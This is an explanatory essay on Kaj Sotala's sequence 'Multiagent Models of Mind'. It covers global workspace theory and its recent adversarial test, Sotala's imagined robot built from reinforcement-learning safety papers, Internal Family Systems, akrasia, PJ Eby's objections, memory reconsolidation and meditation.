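# Kaj Sotala's "Multiagent Models of Mind" and the psychological case for subagents

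## What does the sequence claim, and what does it build on?

*Multiagent Models of Mind* is a series of 22 essays that Kaj Sotala published between January 2019 and December 2023 on LessWrong, a forum about human rationality. Sotala, a Finnish researcher who has also written on the risks of advanced AI, argues that many interacting subsystems make a better model of a person than a single agent with beliefs and goals. He calls such a subsystem a "subagent", meaning something in the mind that pushes thought or behaviour towards its own narrow goal. A subagent need not be conscious or resemble a small person.

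The *Sequence introduction* (2019) begins with the everyday view that people have goals and act on their beliefs to reach them. Sotala calls this view a "leaky abstraction", a term from computer science. An abstraction hides details to make something simpler to work with, as when a writer saves a file without knowing how the disk stores it. It leaks when the hidden details affect the result. Sotala credits the point to earlier LessWrong writing, in particular Scott Alexander's essays about a robot that fires a laser at whatever its camera registers as blue. To an onlooker, the robot seems to want to rid the world of blue. But it keeps firing at a blue hologram and never attacks the projector, because its program contains no such goal and only fires the laser when a colour threshold is met.

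Sotala then uses this point to criticise LessWrong's founding essays, the "Sequences" that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the late 2000s. Those essays attribute many failures of rationality to cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Sotala thinks that in retrospect learning about biases has not made people much more effective, and calls the assumption behind this approach the biggest flaw of the Sequences. If a person is one agent pursuing its goals, the natural place to look for irrationality is in faulty reasoning about how to reach them. But if the mind consists of several subsystems, a person can also act badly because the subsystems conflict, even when each responds sensibly to what it has learned.

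Sotala presents the first half of this charge as an impression, and the introduction contains no data on whether studying biases helps. The second half does not depend on the first. Sotala wants to keep the agent model, which is often useful, and the series is about the cases where it fails.

### How the series grew

Sotala's interest in the subject began with his own experience with Internal Family Systems (IFS), a psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s. He posted an account of what he had got out of it on 30 November 2018, five weeks before the sequence's introduction. IFS treats the mind as a set of parts that a client can speak with, and Sotala models these parts as subagents. Parts called exiles hold painful memories, and parts called protectors keep them out of awareness. A protector can be a manager, which acts before the pain begins, perhaps by steering a person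 away from any situation that could end in rejection. It can also be a firefighter, which acts once the pain has begun, perhaps by prompting the person to drink. Sotala had avoided IFS for years because it sounded fake and his own mind did not seem to him to divide that way. The techniques worked for him when he tried them, although he still experienced his parts more as fragments of belief and expectation than as personalities.

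That experience shaped the sequence. In the eleven posts from 2019, including the introduction, Sotala tries to arrive at something close to IFS from mechanisms that a sceptic could accept, using neuroscience, an imagined robot and a theory of akrasia (acting against one's own judgement of what is best). Six posts in May and June 2020 cover what Buddhists call the three characteristics of existence: impermanence, no-self and unsatisfactoriness. Five more followed at long intervals, the last on 11 December 2023. In the introduction, Sotala also promised a strand on the game theory of minds and communities, about beliefs that are dangerous to hold and the parts of a person that suppress them, but the index lists no post under that name. The Foundational Research Institute, which aimed to prevent suffering on a very large scale, supported the work. Its successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk,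 still lists the early posts among its research as *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* (2019).

The general idea is much older. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small, mindless processes, and that intelligence comes from how they combine. LessWrong's list of posts on *Subagents* includes models of inner conflict by Wei Dai from 2009 and Scott Alexander from 2010, and an early attempt by Sotala from 2011. Minsky's agents are too simple to converse with, whereas Schwartz's parts have memories and opinions and will answer questions. Sotala wants to explain the experiences Schwartz describes using mechanisms like Minsky's, so he needs an account of how those mechanisms communicate.

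### The global workspace

The sequence builds on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later turned into a theory about the brain. Its second post summarises Dehaene's book *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014).

On this theory, specialised brain systems work unconsciously and in parallel. They recognise faces, parse sentences, call up memories and prepare movements, and together they produce far more than the rest of the brain could use. Their outputs compete for access to a channel of very limited capacity, and attention and current goals influence which output wins. When one wins, neurons in distant regions start to excite each other in a loop that keeps its content active, which Dehaene calls ignition. The loop also broadcasts the content, so that systems for speech, memory and planning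 can use it. According to the theory, being conscious of something means that it is available in this way.

Dehaene holds that the workspace contains only one item, or "chunk", at a time. This seems to conflict with the finding that people can keep several digits in mind. Sotala answers that separate short-term stores hold the digits and refresh them by putting them back into the workspace one at a time, in quick rotation.

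Much of the evidence comes from masking, in which showing a second image just after a first can prevent people from seeing the first. In a study published in 2007, Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene flashed a digit, followed it with a mask, and varied the delay between the two in small steps while recording electrical activity from the scalp. People mostly failed to see the digit at delays under about 50 milliseconds and mostly saw it at longer ones, with an abrupt change between the two. In roughly the first quarter of a second, the visual areas did considerable processing of the digit even when the person didn't see it. A later response, starting after about 270 milliseconds and spread over frontal, parietal and temporal regions, rose abruptly as the delay increased, just as reports of seeing the digit did.

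That is what one would expect if content either enters the workspace or does not. But a person who sees the digit also makes a decision about it and prepares to report it, so the late response could come from those steps instead.

### Subagents as rules

Workspace theory alone describes how brain systems share information, but not what they do with it. To explain that, Sotala follows a suggestion of Dehaene's and treats the workspace as the shared memory of a production system, a kind of program made of if-then rules. When the contents of the memory meet a rule's condition, the rule's action changes those contents. In Sotala's version, subagents implement the rules. When several conditions hold at once, the subagents compete over what enters consciousness next. Suppose an invitation to a party comes to mind. One subagent responds with an image of being laughed at. That image meets the condition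 of another subagent, which supplies an excuse for staying at home. The person may experience this process as thinking over whether to go.

Sotala's *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* (2019) extends the idea to deliberate thought. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized the contrast between a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, effortful System 2. Many psychologists, including Keith Stanovich, who coined the terms, have since replaced them with "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing, because neither original label refers to a single system. The traits that people ascribe to each type also do not reliably occur together. For example, a skilled typist types without monitoring each keystroke, yet never starts typing unintentionally. Or suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, nearly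 everyone first thinks of ten cents, though the correct answer is five. The wrong answer comes to mind involuntarily, but only because they meant to solve the problem.

Jonathan Evans and Stanovich therefore proposed a narrower definition in 2013. Type 2 processing uses working memory to reason about hypothetical cases while keeping them separate from one's picture of the real world; Type 1 is everything else. Sotala infers, though they do not say so, that Type 2 thought must consist largely of Type 1 steps. For example, when multiplying 17 × 24, one of Kahneman's examples of effortful thought, most adults get 10 × 24 = 240 more or less automatically. They hold on to the 240 and the original problem, work out 7 × 24 = 168 the same way, and add the two to reach 408. The automatic steps produce the intermediate results that working memory carries forward.

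To show that he had not picked a convenient case, Sotala went through the first ten of Kahneman's examples of System 2 at work. In counting the letter *a* on a page, an automatic comparison spots each *a* and a rule adds one to a running total. Only one example, searching memory to identify a surprising sound, left him unsure of the mechanism. He based these explanations on reasoning rather than experiments, and his scheme is flexible enough that it could probably be made to fit more examples. The Evans and Stanovich definition supports his conclusion better, because the conclusion follows fairly directly from it. Evans had already compared Type 2 systems to "ad hoc committees" that form for one problem and then disband, with some rapid, preconscious process choosing the members.

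If this is right, no separate rational self oversees and corrects the subagents. Deliberate thought can correct a bias only when an automatic process recognises the situation and the person has already learned a better procedure for it. A person could also learn a bad rule, such as replacing every 4 with a 5. This makes Sotala's complaint about the Sequences more specific, since learning the name of a bias doesn't teach someone to recognise when it is happening or what to do instead.

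### The theory under test

The most demanding test so far of Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory came from the Cogitate Consortium, which published its results in *Nature* in April 2025. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared it with integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself. Advocates of integrated information theory locate this capacity mainly towards the back of the cortex, whereas Dehaene's version of the workspace relies heavily on the prefrontal cortex, at the front. Advocates of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, then left data collection and analysis to neutral teams.

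The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and watched for two rare targets. Because the targets were rare, most pictures required no response, which partly answers the objection about reporting. The teams scanned 120 people with functional MRI and recorded magnetic fields from the heads of 102 others. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull.

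The workspace theory did best on broad categories. The teams could tell from prefrontal activity whether a person was looking at a face or an object, even when the picture was irrelevant to the task. Their accuracy in the electrode data was about 70 per cent, compared with above 95 per cent from the back of the brain. But they found no prefrontal trace of which particular face or object it was, though the participants had clearly seen this. The participants had also clearly seen which way each face was turned, but the only prefrontal trace of that was a faint magnetic signal that may have leaked from elsewhere.

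The result for timing was worse. When a picture gives way to a blank screen, experience changes, so the workspace should update and the prefrontal cortex should ignite again. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none responded again as predicted when it disappeared. The method could detect this pattern, since it did so at ten sites in the visual cortex. The third prediction was brief communication between prefrontal and visual areas. The agreed measure did not support it, but a second, exploratory measure did.

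Integrated information theory also wrongly predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the picture. Its advocates accepted that result but took the other results as evidence that consciousness needs neither the prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting. The consortium declined to name a winner.

Dehaene, who wrote the response for the workspace side, still defends a role for the prefrontal cortex in consciousness. In a February lecture at the Collège de France, he pointed to experiments that require no report (Dehaene, 2026). In one, from 2022, Vishal Kapoor and colleagues showed monkeys competing upward and downward motion and used involuntary eye movements to infer which one they saw. Prefrontal neurons tuned to one direction or the other switched on and off as the perception changed. This answers the objection about reporting better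 than masking can. It also suggests that single neurons may carry fine detail that coarser recordings miss, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they had no single-neuron data. But the monkey experiment does not explain the missing response when the picture vanished. A defender could say that the disappearance wasn't broadcast because participants had no reason to care about it. But then either they were not conscious of it, which is hard to believe when they were looking straight at the picture, or they were conscious of something that never reached the workspace.

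In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out a further test in monkeys and mice. The Bernstein Network, an association of computational neuroscientists, reported that the Cogitate team was finalising a second large experiment. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) treats the result as a bigger problem for the field's measurements than for its theories.

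Most of Sotala's model does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. For subagents to compete over what enters consciousness, and for deliberate thought to chain their outputs together, the mind needs a channel that holds little at a time and that many systems can read. It doesn't matter where in the brain the channel is or when it updates. Ferrante and colleagues distinguish the computational core of each theory from its proposed location in the brain, and say that they could test only the location. Their results therefore don't count against the part Sotala relies on, but that part hasn't faced a comparable test. If the prefrontal cortex turns out to broadcast categories without fine detail, that might even fit his model, since his subagents mostly exchange messages like "this is dangerous".

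Sotala is more open to challenge where he equates the contents of the workspace with the contents of consciousness. The posts on introspection and meditation depend on something close to this, because they treat careful observation of one's own experience as observation of the messages that pass between subagents. If people can be conscious of things that no system has broadcast, or if subagents exchange a lot of information outside consciousness, introspection is a less reliable guide to the workings of the mind than those posts assume. Sotala has said that an exact match between the two is probably too strong a claim, and that what he notices when he works on his own emotions seems to be only a small part of what is happening.

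## How would a mind made of subagents work, and are they really agents?

Sotala answers this question most fully in *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), where he designs an imaginary robot that has to learn in the real world without destroying itself. He adds a component each time the design falls short, and the finished robot looks a lot like Schwartz's picture of the mind. Sotala uses it to argue only that something like IFS could be true, and he warns that the details need not match human brains.

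### Building the robot

A robot that learns by trial and error may be destroyed by a mistake, and it may forget the mistakes it survives. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied this forgetting in programs that learn to play games from a store of past experience. Once such a program avoids a disaster, examples of the disaster become rare in the store or disappear from it. Training then stops discouraging the fatal moves, and the program gradually starts making them again.

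To fix this, Lipton and colleagues kept a separate, permanent list of danger states, the situations that came shortly before each disaster. A second network, the fear model, learned from this list and a list of safe states to estimate the probability *F* that a new situation would soon end in disaster. They then subtracted *λF*, where *λ* sets how much fear counts, from the value the program learned to expect from a move. On toy problems the program learned to avoid disaster indefinitely, and in the Atari game Asteroids it scored higher and lost fewer lives.

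A lot depends on how many steps before a disaster the list covers. Sotala notes that a robot which stores the mere sight of a stove as a danger state will develop a phobia of stoves. Lipton and colleagues had the opposite problem when the list covered too few steps, because the alarm came only once disaster was inevitable.

They also told their program in advance what counted as a disaster, which nobody can do for a robot in the real world. Sotala therefore gives his robot sensors for damage and low battery. When their combined distress signal passes a threshold, the robot stops everything else to escape, and it stores the situation along with those that led up to it. Later it replays the memory in the global workspace, which trains a fear model. The fear model then responds to imagined situations as well as real ones, so even planning to touch a hot stove triggers it.

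A fear signal still comes too late if the danger is hunting the robot. Sotala's example is a mob protesting against technological unemployment, which the robot should avoid meeting at all. To handle such cases, he borrows from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). In its experiments, a human watched a game-playing program for four and a half hours, blocked its catastrophic moves and substituted safe ones. A second program, the Blocker, learned to imitate the human and then took over. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, it cut deaths per frame from 0.005 to 0.0001. For comparison, the team also trained programs that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but had no moves blocked. These programs never stopped causing catastrophes.

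Sotala turns the Blocker into a manager and pairs one with each fear model. The manager learns which actions will eventually trigger the fear model and blocks them in advance. If the fear model reacts to the protesters' placards, for example, the manager might keep the robot away from their headquarters. This is harder than the task Saunders and colleagues tested. They deliberately chose catastrophes that the program could avert at the last moment, for instance by moving its paddle up, and they noted that preventing other kinds requires a much better understanding of the environment.

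Neither experiment involved voting either. Lipton and colleagues' fear model adjusted the rewards of a single learner, and the Blocker overrode a learner's moves. The two papers support keeping a separate memory for danger and a separate mechanism for blocking, but Sotala himself added the society of competing subagents.

Sotala completes the robot's design with three more components. A firefighter tries to get the robot out of danger once the fear model is active. A default planner proposes whatever it predicts will bring the most reward, but has few votes. A self-narrator watches what the robot does and records it as the story of one agent: "I, Robby the Robot, made breakfast".

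### The voting rule

At each time step, the subagents send the workspace "mental objects", such as a feeling of fear or an intention to make breakfast. One object enters, chosen at random with probability proportional to its votes. An intention becomes an action only if it stays in the workspace for several steps.

Sotala gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are illustrative. Suppose the planner casts 2 votes for cooking, while a manager casts 6 votes and a fear model 2 for other objects. Cooking then has a 20 per cent chance of entering the workspace at each step. If the action requires cooking to enter the workspace three steps in a row, and the draws are independent, the chance of this over the next three steps is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If the manager moves its 6 votes to cooking, the chance rises to 80 per cent per step and 51.2 per cent over three steps.

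The robot can keep trying, but with these numbers it would need 155 steps on average to complete its first run of three without the manager's support, and about five with it. To an observer, the unsupported robot would seem to put off cooking for a long time and then start for no obvious reason. The rule also favours doing nothing, because an opponent has to win only one draw to break a run. If two rival intentions have half the votes each, there is a three in four chance that neither wins all of the next three draws. Real draws would hardly be independent, since whatever enters the workspace affects what the subagents submit next. For example, a frightening image could bring in more votes for fear.

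Subagents can't see each other, only what reaches the workspace, but they can still form alliances. For example, a curiosity subagent might propose poking the stove again while the planner proposes cooking dinner. If a manager votes for dinner, the poking happens less often, so the manager learns to support the planner. It can learn in the same way to vote for any distraction that keeps a feared action out of the workspace.

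This makes managers hard to detect. The robot may just lose interest in a good idea or keep forgetting about it. The narrator has access to intentions and actions but not to the votes behind them, so it records that Robby is sometimes forgetful. It describes a single character even when several subagents produced the behaviour.

Sotala thinks something similar may explain why people with little inner conflict feel unified, while people with addictions readily describe a separate voice. One person interviewed for a radio programme had named theirs Stan. Sotala admits he doesn't fit this pattern, because he has had plenty of inner conflict but no person-like parts.

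The design also has a serious flaw, because managers and firefighters learn to keep the fear model quiet rather than to keep the robot safe. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and here the target is the fear model's alarm. If thinking about the protesters' headquarters sets off the alarm, a manager may block the thought, and then the robot can't reason about the danger at all.

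A firefighter can do the same with any sufficiently absorbing distraction. Sotala's robot flees the stove and calms itself with pictures of beautiful naked robots. That arouses a fear of never getting breakfast made, which a second firefighter suppresses with more pictures. When the first fear fades, the first firefighter withdraws its votes, the fear about breakfast wins, and the robot rushes back to the stove, where the cycle can begin again.

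### Akrasia as disagreement

Philosophers usually treat akrasia as a puzzle about a single agent. Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* presents it as a conflict between two claims. The first is that someone who judges A better than B, and believes she is free to do A, will try to do A if she tries to do either. The second is that people sometimes make that judgement but try to do B. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), Sotala describes akrasia as "subagent disagreement about what to do." He in effect gives up the first claim, because in his model the subagent that makes the judgement need not control the action. The planner can conclude that it is time to work while most of the votes go to something else.

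Sotala then has to explain why people often do change their behaviour. If someone points out a quicker order for his daily chores, he will probably say "oh" and adopt it. He calls this coherence, meaning that people switch to a better strategy for their goals when they become aware of one.

Sotala draws on work by the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and colleagues to explain how this vote works in the brain. *Selection and the basal ganglia* describes the problem that arises when several systems need the same limbs at the same time, and proposes that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, solve it. In the model Sotala adopts, brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for and against actions, and a strong bid leads to inhibition of its rivals. He gives the example of a diner in Jurassic Park whose hunger system is winning until velociraptors burst in through the window.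 The threat system's bid then overtakes it, and the diner runs. Bids are also weighted by what is at stake, and protectors' bids weigh heavily because they concern catastrophes.

Neuroscientists still disagree about this mechanism. The basal ganglia may pick a single winner, or they may adjust many possible actions by degrees and leave the final choice to later motor areas. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* describes both views and presents the second as well supported. Sotala's account could still hold if the second view is right, since the systems would still compete, but the winning bid would not be chosen in the basal ganglia.

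Habit can explain some failures without a protector. In a habit, a cue triggers a response directly, whereas goal-directed control compares the likely outcomes and is slower. Heavy practice and stress both favour habit, and chronically stressed rats become insensitive to changes in the rewards their actions bring. Sotala gives the example of looking at his phone when bored. He thinks his mind produced more ideas when he let it wander, but those benefits are more remote and less certain, while the phone rewards him immediately and occasionally leads him to an excellent article. On his account, the habit survives because some subsystems remain unconvinced that letting his mind wander is better. He finds even entrenched habits fairly easy to change when the new one is plainly better.

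Protectors can also accumulate, each dealing with a problem that earlier ones caused or failed to solve. Sotala describes a man, Eric, who grew up in a home where disagreement was unsafe and developed a protector that makes him agree to every request. As an adult he has no time left for his own needs, but refusing still feels dangerous, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for something. Requests reach him anyway, and eventually a third protector brings on exhaustion and depression, which give him an acceptable excuse for not keeping his promises. Sotala thinks most people get by with a milder version of this, but under severe stress or in a new environment the protectors may trigger each other until the person can hardly plan.

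Sotala concludes that people can change a behaviour when three conditions are met. The mind as a whole must consider it sufficiently probable that the new behaviour is better. The new behaviour must not be blocked by a heavily weighted subagent, such as a protector. The person must also have enough slack in their life to try out new behaviours and evaluate them. Eric's attempts to say no fail because they don't meet the second condition.

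This account seems hard to falsify. If a manager can act unnoticed and use any distraction, it can be invoked to explain any failure to act. The first condition is just as hard to test when the only evidence of what the mind as a whole believes is whether the behaviour changed. And if every process that favours the other action counts as a subagent, akrasia is subagent disagreement by definition. The findings about stress and habit don't support the account, because they would hold even if there were no protectors.

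A real test would have to identify the manager before the failure, using evidence other than the failure itself. If managers work as they do in the robot, one tied to a particular fear should distract a person from the same topic in different ways. Suppose a woman reaches for her phone whenever she sits down to her tax return. If a manager is responsible, taking away the phone should make her turn to something else, such as cleaning the kitchen. The phone should also tempt her less during equally dull work that she doesn't fear. If she simply has a habit of checking her phone when bored, she should reach for it during any dull task. Sotala reports no such test, and his evidence is mostly that the account fits his own experience.

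### Eby's objection

PJ Eby, a LessWrong commenter who helps clients change their habits and emotional reactions, accepted many of these observations but thought agents were the wrong explanation. In 2019 he argued that a good reduction explains something complicated through simpler things, and that dividing a person into "lots of mini-people" doesn't do that.

Eby thought ordinary learning could explain exiles, firefighters and managers without assuming that the mind has parts. Some experiences are so painful that people refuse to face the possibility of having them again. Anything that keeps that possibility out of mind brings relief, and the relief makes the same behaviour more likely next time, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. One person learns to make excuses, and another learns to aim for such perfection that nobody could reject them. Eby also thought the brain has a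 limited set of built-in responses, which he called mental muscles, such as punishing or seeking care through distress, and that learning determines what triggers them.

He also thought that talk of agents misleads people who are trying to fix a problem. A teapot under a thermostat can turn off the heating, which will puzzle someone who thinks of the thermostat as wanting a certain temperature, but not someone who knows about its sensor. He said people can often disrupt a critical inner voice by imagining the same words in a squeaky tone, which would make no sense if an agent inside them wanted to criticise. This is a fair point against person-like parts, but a weaker one against Sotala's robot, whose simple learned responses could also break down when their cues change.

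Sotala made much the same reply. His subagents send objects to the workspace and learn from the results, and nothing about them requires a small person. His definition of an agent covers even a thermostat. He also doubted that reinforcement explained some of his own compulsions. The urge to keep playing a game could return first thing in the morning, when he no longer had any pain to escape and playing would cause some. Eby answered that something that has often brought relief can become rewarding in its own right (secondary reinforcement), and that a later cost counts for less than an immediate reward (discounting). These are standard features of learning, and they explain the example without assuming a stuck part. Sotala later said that they had been talking past each other. By reinforcement learning he had meant one unified learner, whereas Eby meant many local mechanisms, which Sotala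 regarded as his own view too.

In a longer reply that October, Sotala also conceded that the brain is unlikely to have dedicated innate hardware for each pattern of behaviour, and that the language of agents had slightly misled him when he described the subagents as doing their own learning. He even wondered about renaming the series. But he didn't see a deep difference between an agent and a set of rules. Eby's passive version, in which a stored record of past threats triggers a response when the cues match, sounded to him like a description of the agent's implementation. Eby replied that a reduction is supposed to explain the implementation.

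Eby is right on that point. Sotala's best defence of the word "agent" is practical. He compares the mind to a parliament, which can be treated as a single decision-maker, but to predict its votes it helps to know what the members want and who makes deals with whom. Similarly, it is easier to say that a manager has allied itself with the planner than to trace how each vote got reinforced, though both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

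By *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022), Sotala had settled on something close to Eby's position. He writes that parts are "clusters of beliefs and emotions and values" that become active at different times. They are more than a metaphor but not full subminds. His example is a client whose "confuser" part muddles her thoughts when they turn unpleasant. In his account, confusion once happened to relieve her discomfort, and a learning system picked up the pattern and began to repeat it, without any sentient being in her brain trying to confuse her. About a year later, Sotala said he still agreed with the general picture, though his model had become more detailed.

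Much of the remaining disagreement is about which language helps people. An instructor at workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, told Eby that participants often complain of akrasia and want to subdue it. When he asks them to suppose that the resisting part is intelligent and might be right, some realise that they hate their jobs. Eby preferred to ask people what happens when they imagine working harder. Sometimes, he said, the problem is a belief that only hard workers are good people, and looking for a sensible goal behind the resistance doesn't help. Both men were describing their own practice and did not compare outcomes.

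Sotala and Eby also differ on a smaller question of fact. Sotala suspects that a learned pattern includes a partial snapshot of the brain's state when it formed, so that a client who talks with a part from age six is in some sense talking with a six-year-old. If so, triggering the pattern should bring back other feelings and ways of thinking from that age, beyond the response to the trigger itself. Eby's mental muscles alone would not predict this. But he already accepts that some memories are tied to the state in which people formed them, so their views are close here too.

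## How are therapy and meditation supposed to resolve inner conflict, and do they?

People may be able to unlearn the patterns behind their inner conflicts if those patterns were learned in the first place. Sotala takes his account of how this happens from *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* (2012), by the psychotherapists Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley. They trace much of human behaviour to schemas, which are learned and usually unspoken models of how the world works. A schema combines memories of a past problem with a strategy for avoiding it. Sotala thinks that most of the parts in IFS are probably schemas, though he also uses "subagent" for systems that aren't schemas, such as those that recognise objects.

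### Changing a schema

One of the book's cases is Richard, a man in his thirties who did well at work but could not bring himself to speak in meetings. Whenever he had something to say, he thought "Who am I to think I know what's right?" His therapist asked him to imagine making a useful comment and feeling confident about it, rather than arguing with the thought. She wanted to find out what he expected to go wrong. Richard thought of his father, an assertive man whom people hated. He had concluded as a child that confidence makes a person hateful, and his self-doubt kept him from being confident.

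The therapist wrote this down on a card, and Richard read it every day for two weeks, noticing how true it felt. In a meeting during those weeks, he kept quiet about an idea, and a moment later a colleague confidently proposed the same thing. Everyone looked pleased. This struck Richard, because his schema had led him to expect the opposite. In the next session, the therapist had him relive holding back, including his certainty that speaking up would make people dislike him, and then seeing the pleased faces. She repeated the pairing several times. Richard later reported that speaking up was no longer a big deal, and when she tried to provoke the old fear, he found it strange that he had ever had it.

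Ecker and colleagues attribute such changes to memory reconsolidation. Neuroscientists used to think that an emotional memory became permanent once the brain had stored it. Experiments since the late 1990s suggest that reactivating a memory can make it changeable for a few hours, after which the brain stores it again. Ecker and colleagues add that something must also contradict what the memory leads the person to expect. The therapy changes the general rule but leaves the memory of events intact, so Richard would still remember that people hated his father.

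Richard must have seen confident people being liked many times before. On this account, those experiences changed nothing because the schema was not active in his mind when he had them. Sotala connects this to the global workspace, where other systems can compare a conscious belief with the information they hold. The method can't work if no contradicting experience exists. The book describes Tómas, who longed for someone important in his life to understand him and pointed out that a therapist paid to be empathetic could not be that person.

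### Unblending and Self

IFS reaches similar memories in a different way. A person who is blended with a part takes its thoughts as fact. To unblend, they might picture the part as a figure, such as a talking fox, and ask it questions. Sotala suggests that this sends the subagent's output through the brain's systems for imagery and conversation. The person can then respond to "I'm going to fail" as they would to a frightened friend, without believing it or pushing it away.

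A client repeats this with every part that turns up. Schwartz says the Self then remains, and he believes everyone has this calm, curious and compassionate Self underneath their parts. Sotala found this claim the hardest to accept, because a mind made of subagents has no obvious place for a true self. He resolves this by treating Self as a state of the whole system. He describes protectors as emergency overrides, and Self as how the mind works when no subagent has outsized influence over its decisions. He thinks a mind that isn't reacting to a perceived threat would naturally be open and curious, because the best time to explore and make friends is when you are safe.

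Sotala also has an explanation of why Self should heal. Richard's therapist had to find an experience that contradicted one particular belief, but Sotala thinks extreme fears all end in the same prediction, that the feared event would be unbearable. Recalling the event while remaining calm contradicts that prediction. Someone terrified of being left alone can lose the terror this way and still prefer company. Compassion may also help. In *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"*, Sotala suggests that treating a lonely childhood memory as one would treat a lonely child brings the experience of being cared for into the memory.

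He has said that when he reaches the original memory from Self, the change basically always happens. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he can always attribute a failure to not having reached the right memory or not being fully in Self. The definition of Self has the same weakness. If a client must treat any impatience or contempt as another part to unblend from, whatever is left will be calm and kind by definition.

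The writer David MacIver, in *My conception of parts work*, explains parts work without a special state. He had been telling Sotala that "Self is a part", and set out what he meant without using either word. People have "stuck modes", bundles of emotional reactions that hardened in some past situation, which correspond to exiles. They also have flexible resources they can use to build an attitude that suits the moment. To free a stuck mode, a person adopts the attitude they needed from someone else at the time. For childhood hurts that is often boundless love, which is why Self looks the way it does in IFS. But MacIver finds that other attitudes sometimes work better, such as that of a mediator who asks two sides good questions, or a mentor who acknowledges that the situation is bad and asks what to do about it. He concludes that there is no clear line between Self and parts.

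If Self is what remains when the overrides are off, people should arrive at much the same state whatever problem they were working on. MacIver, by contrast, would expect the helpful state to vary with the problem, and a brisk mentor to sometimes succeed where compassion fails. His view also more easily explains why Self so closely resembles a good therapist.

### From procrastination to dissociation

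*Subagents, trauma and rationality* applies the same idea to more serious conditions. Schemas are hard to update when the brain stores them in poorly connected memory networks, and Sotala argues that this is a matter of degree. In a mild case, someone who was punished for mishandling official letters now flinches at an envelope before thinking about what is in it. In more serious cases, good experiences fail to change a person's beliefs about themselves. The most severe cases, in his account, are post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), borderline personality disorder and dissociative identity disorder, in which a person seems to switch between distinct identities.

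The mechanism is a vicious circle. When a memory is frightening enough, any reminder sets off an alarm that shuts down careful thought, so the person can never re-examine the memory. Protectors can only keep it out of mind. Sotala gives a harmless example of how avoidance outlasts its cause. He didn't learn to tie his shoelaces as a child, became embarrassed about it, and preferred shoes without laces well into adulthood. Eventually he watched an instructional video meant for parents.

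Sotala presents most of this as standard trauma theory, but parts of it are disputed. One influential school, following the French psychologist Pierre Janet, regards dissociation as a disorder in its own right, not an extreme of normal division. Researchers have also argued for decades about whether people can push traumatic memories out of awareness. Sotala cites a study by Linda Meyer Williams, who traced 136 women 17 years after a hospital had treated them, when they were girls, for sexual abuse. Thirty-eight per cent did not recall the recorded incident. About two-thirds of that group described other abuse in childhood, so reluctance to discuss the subject can't be the main reason. But women who had been younger at the time were more likely to have forgotten, a pattern that ordinary childhood forgetting would also produce. Sotala makes no strong claim about memories that people recover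 in therapy, and accepts that therapists can implant false ones.

Schwartz rejects the idea that trauma creates parts. He told Kseib (2021), in *These parts will fight to the end to protect you*, that people are born with their parts and that trauma only forces them into destructive roles. Sotala therefore explains IFS clients' experiences in a way that the therapy's founder would not accept.

### What meditation adds

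Unblending depends on noticing that one is blended, which is difficult because a blended thought looks like a fact. Sotala thinks meditation trains this ability. He draws on *The Mind Illuminated*, a manual by the meditation teacher and neuroscientist John Yates, and proposes that one subsystem reports on what was recently in consciousness. An angry person needs these reports to know that anger is present. A meditator who keeps returning to the breath has to notice each distraction, which trains the subsystem. In time the meditator may notice a worry as it appears, or see that attention shifts away whenever a certain topic comes up. In the model, this is how a person could notice a manager that works by distraction.

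Sotala argues that with more practice, a meditator can examine the sense of self in the same way. Buddhists call the resulting insight no-self, and it is one of their three characteristics of existence. *A non-mystical explanation of "no-self" (three characteristics series)* treats these characteristics as a rough way to sort the insights that meditation produces. Most people feel that there is someone behind their eyes who watches experience and makes decisions. On Sotala's account, the brain constructs this feeling and puts it into consciousness, much as the robot's narrator writes a story about a single Robby. Meditators report that when they look for the watcher, they find only particular sensations and thoughts, and that intentions appear without anyone having produced them. The person still exists but stops mistaking a model of themselves for the thing that does the thinking.

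Sotala explains craving through predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and tries to reduce the errors. *Predictable Identities 27* (2020), a summary on the blog Ribbonfarm, gives the example of wanting pizza, which means predicting its taste. If there is none in your mouth, you can fetch a slice or drop the prediction, but craving interferes with dropping it. Sotala thinks a craving rests on the false assumptions that you must get the thing to be happy and that you can get it only by craving it. The mind looks selectively for evidence that supports these assumptions. It can then get stuck switching between two contradictory, unpleasant views of the situation, and he identifies suffering with this state. Someone who has seen through the assumptions could still want the pizza and go out for it, but would not suffer without it.

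A LessWrong reader raised a good objection to the idea that switching between incompatible interpretations causes suffering. When each eye sees a different picture, perception switches back and forth between the two and nobody suffers, so the switching can't be what hurts. Sotala can reply that both interpretations are unpleasant when someone is craving, but then he still has to explain the unpleasantness.

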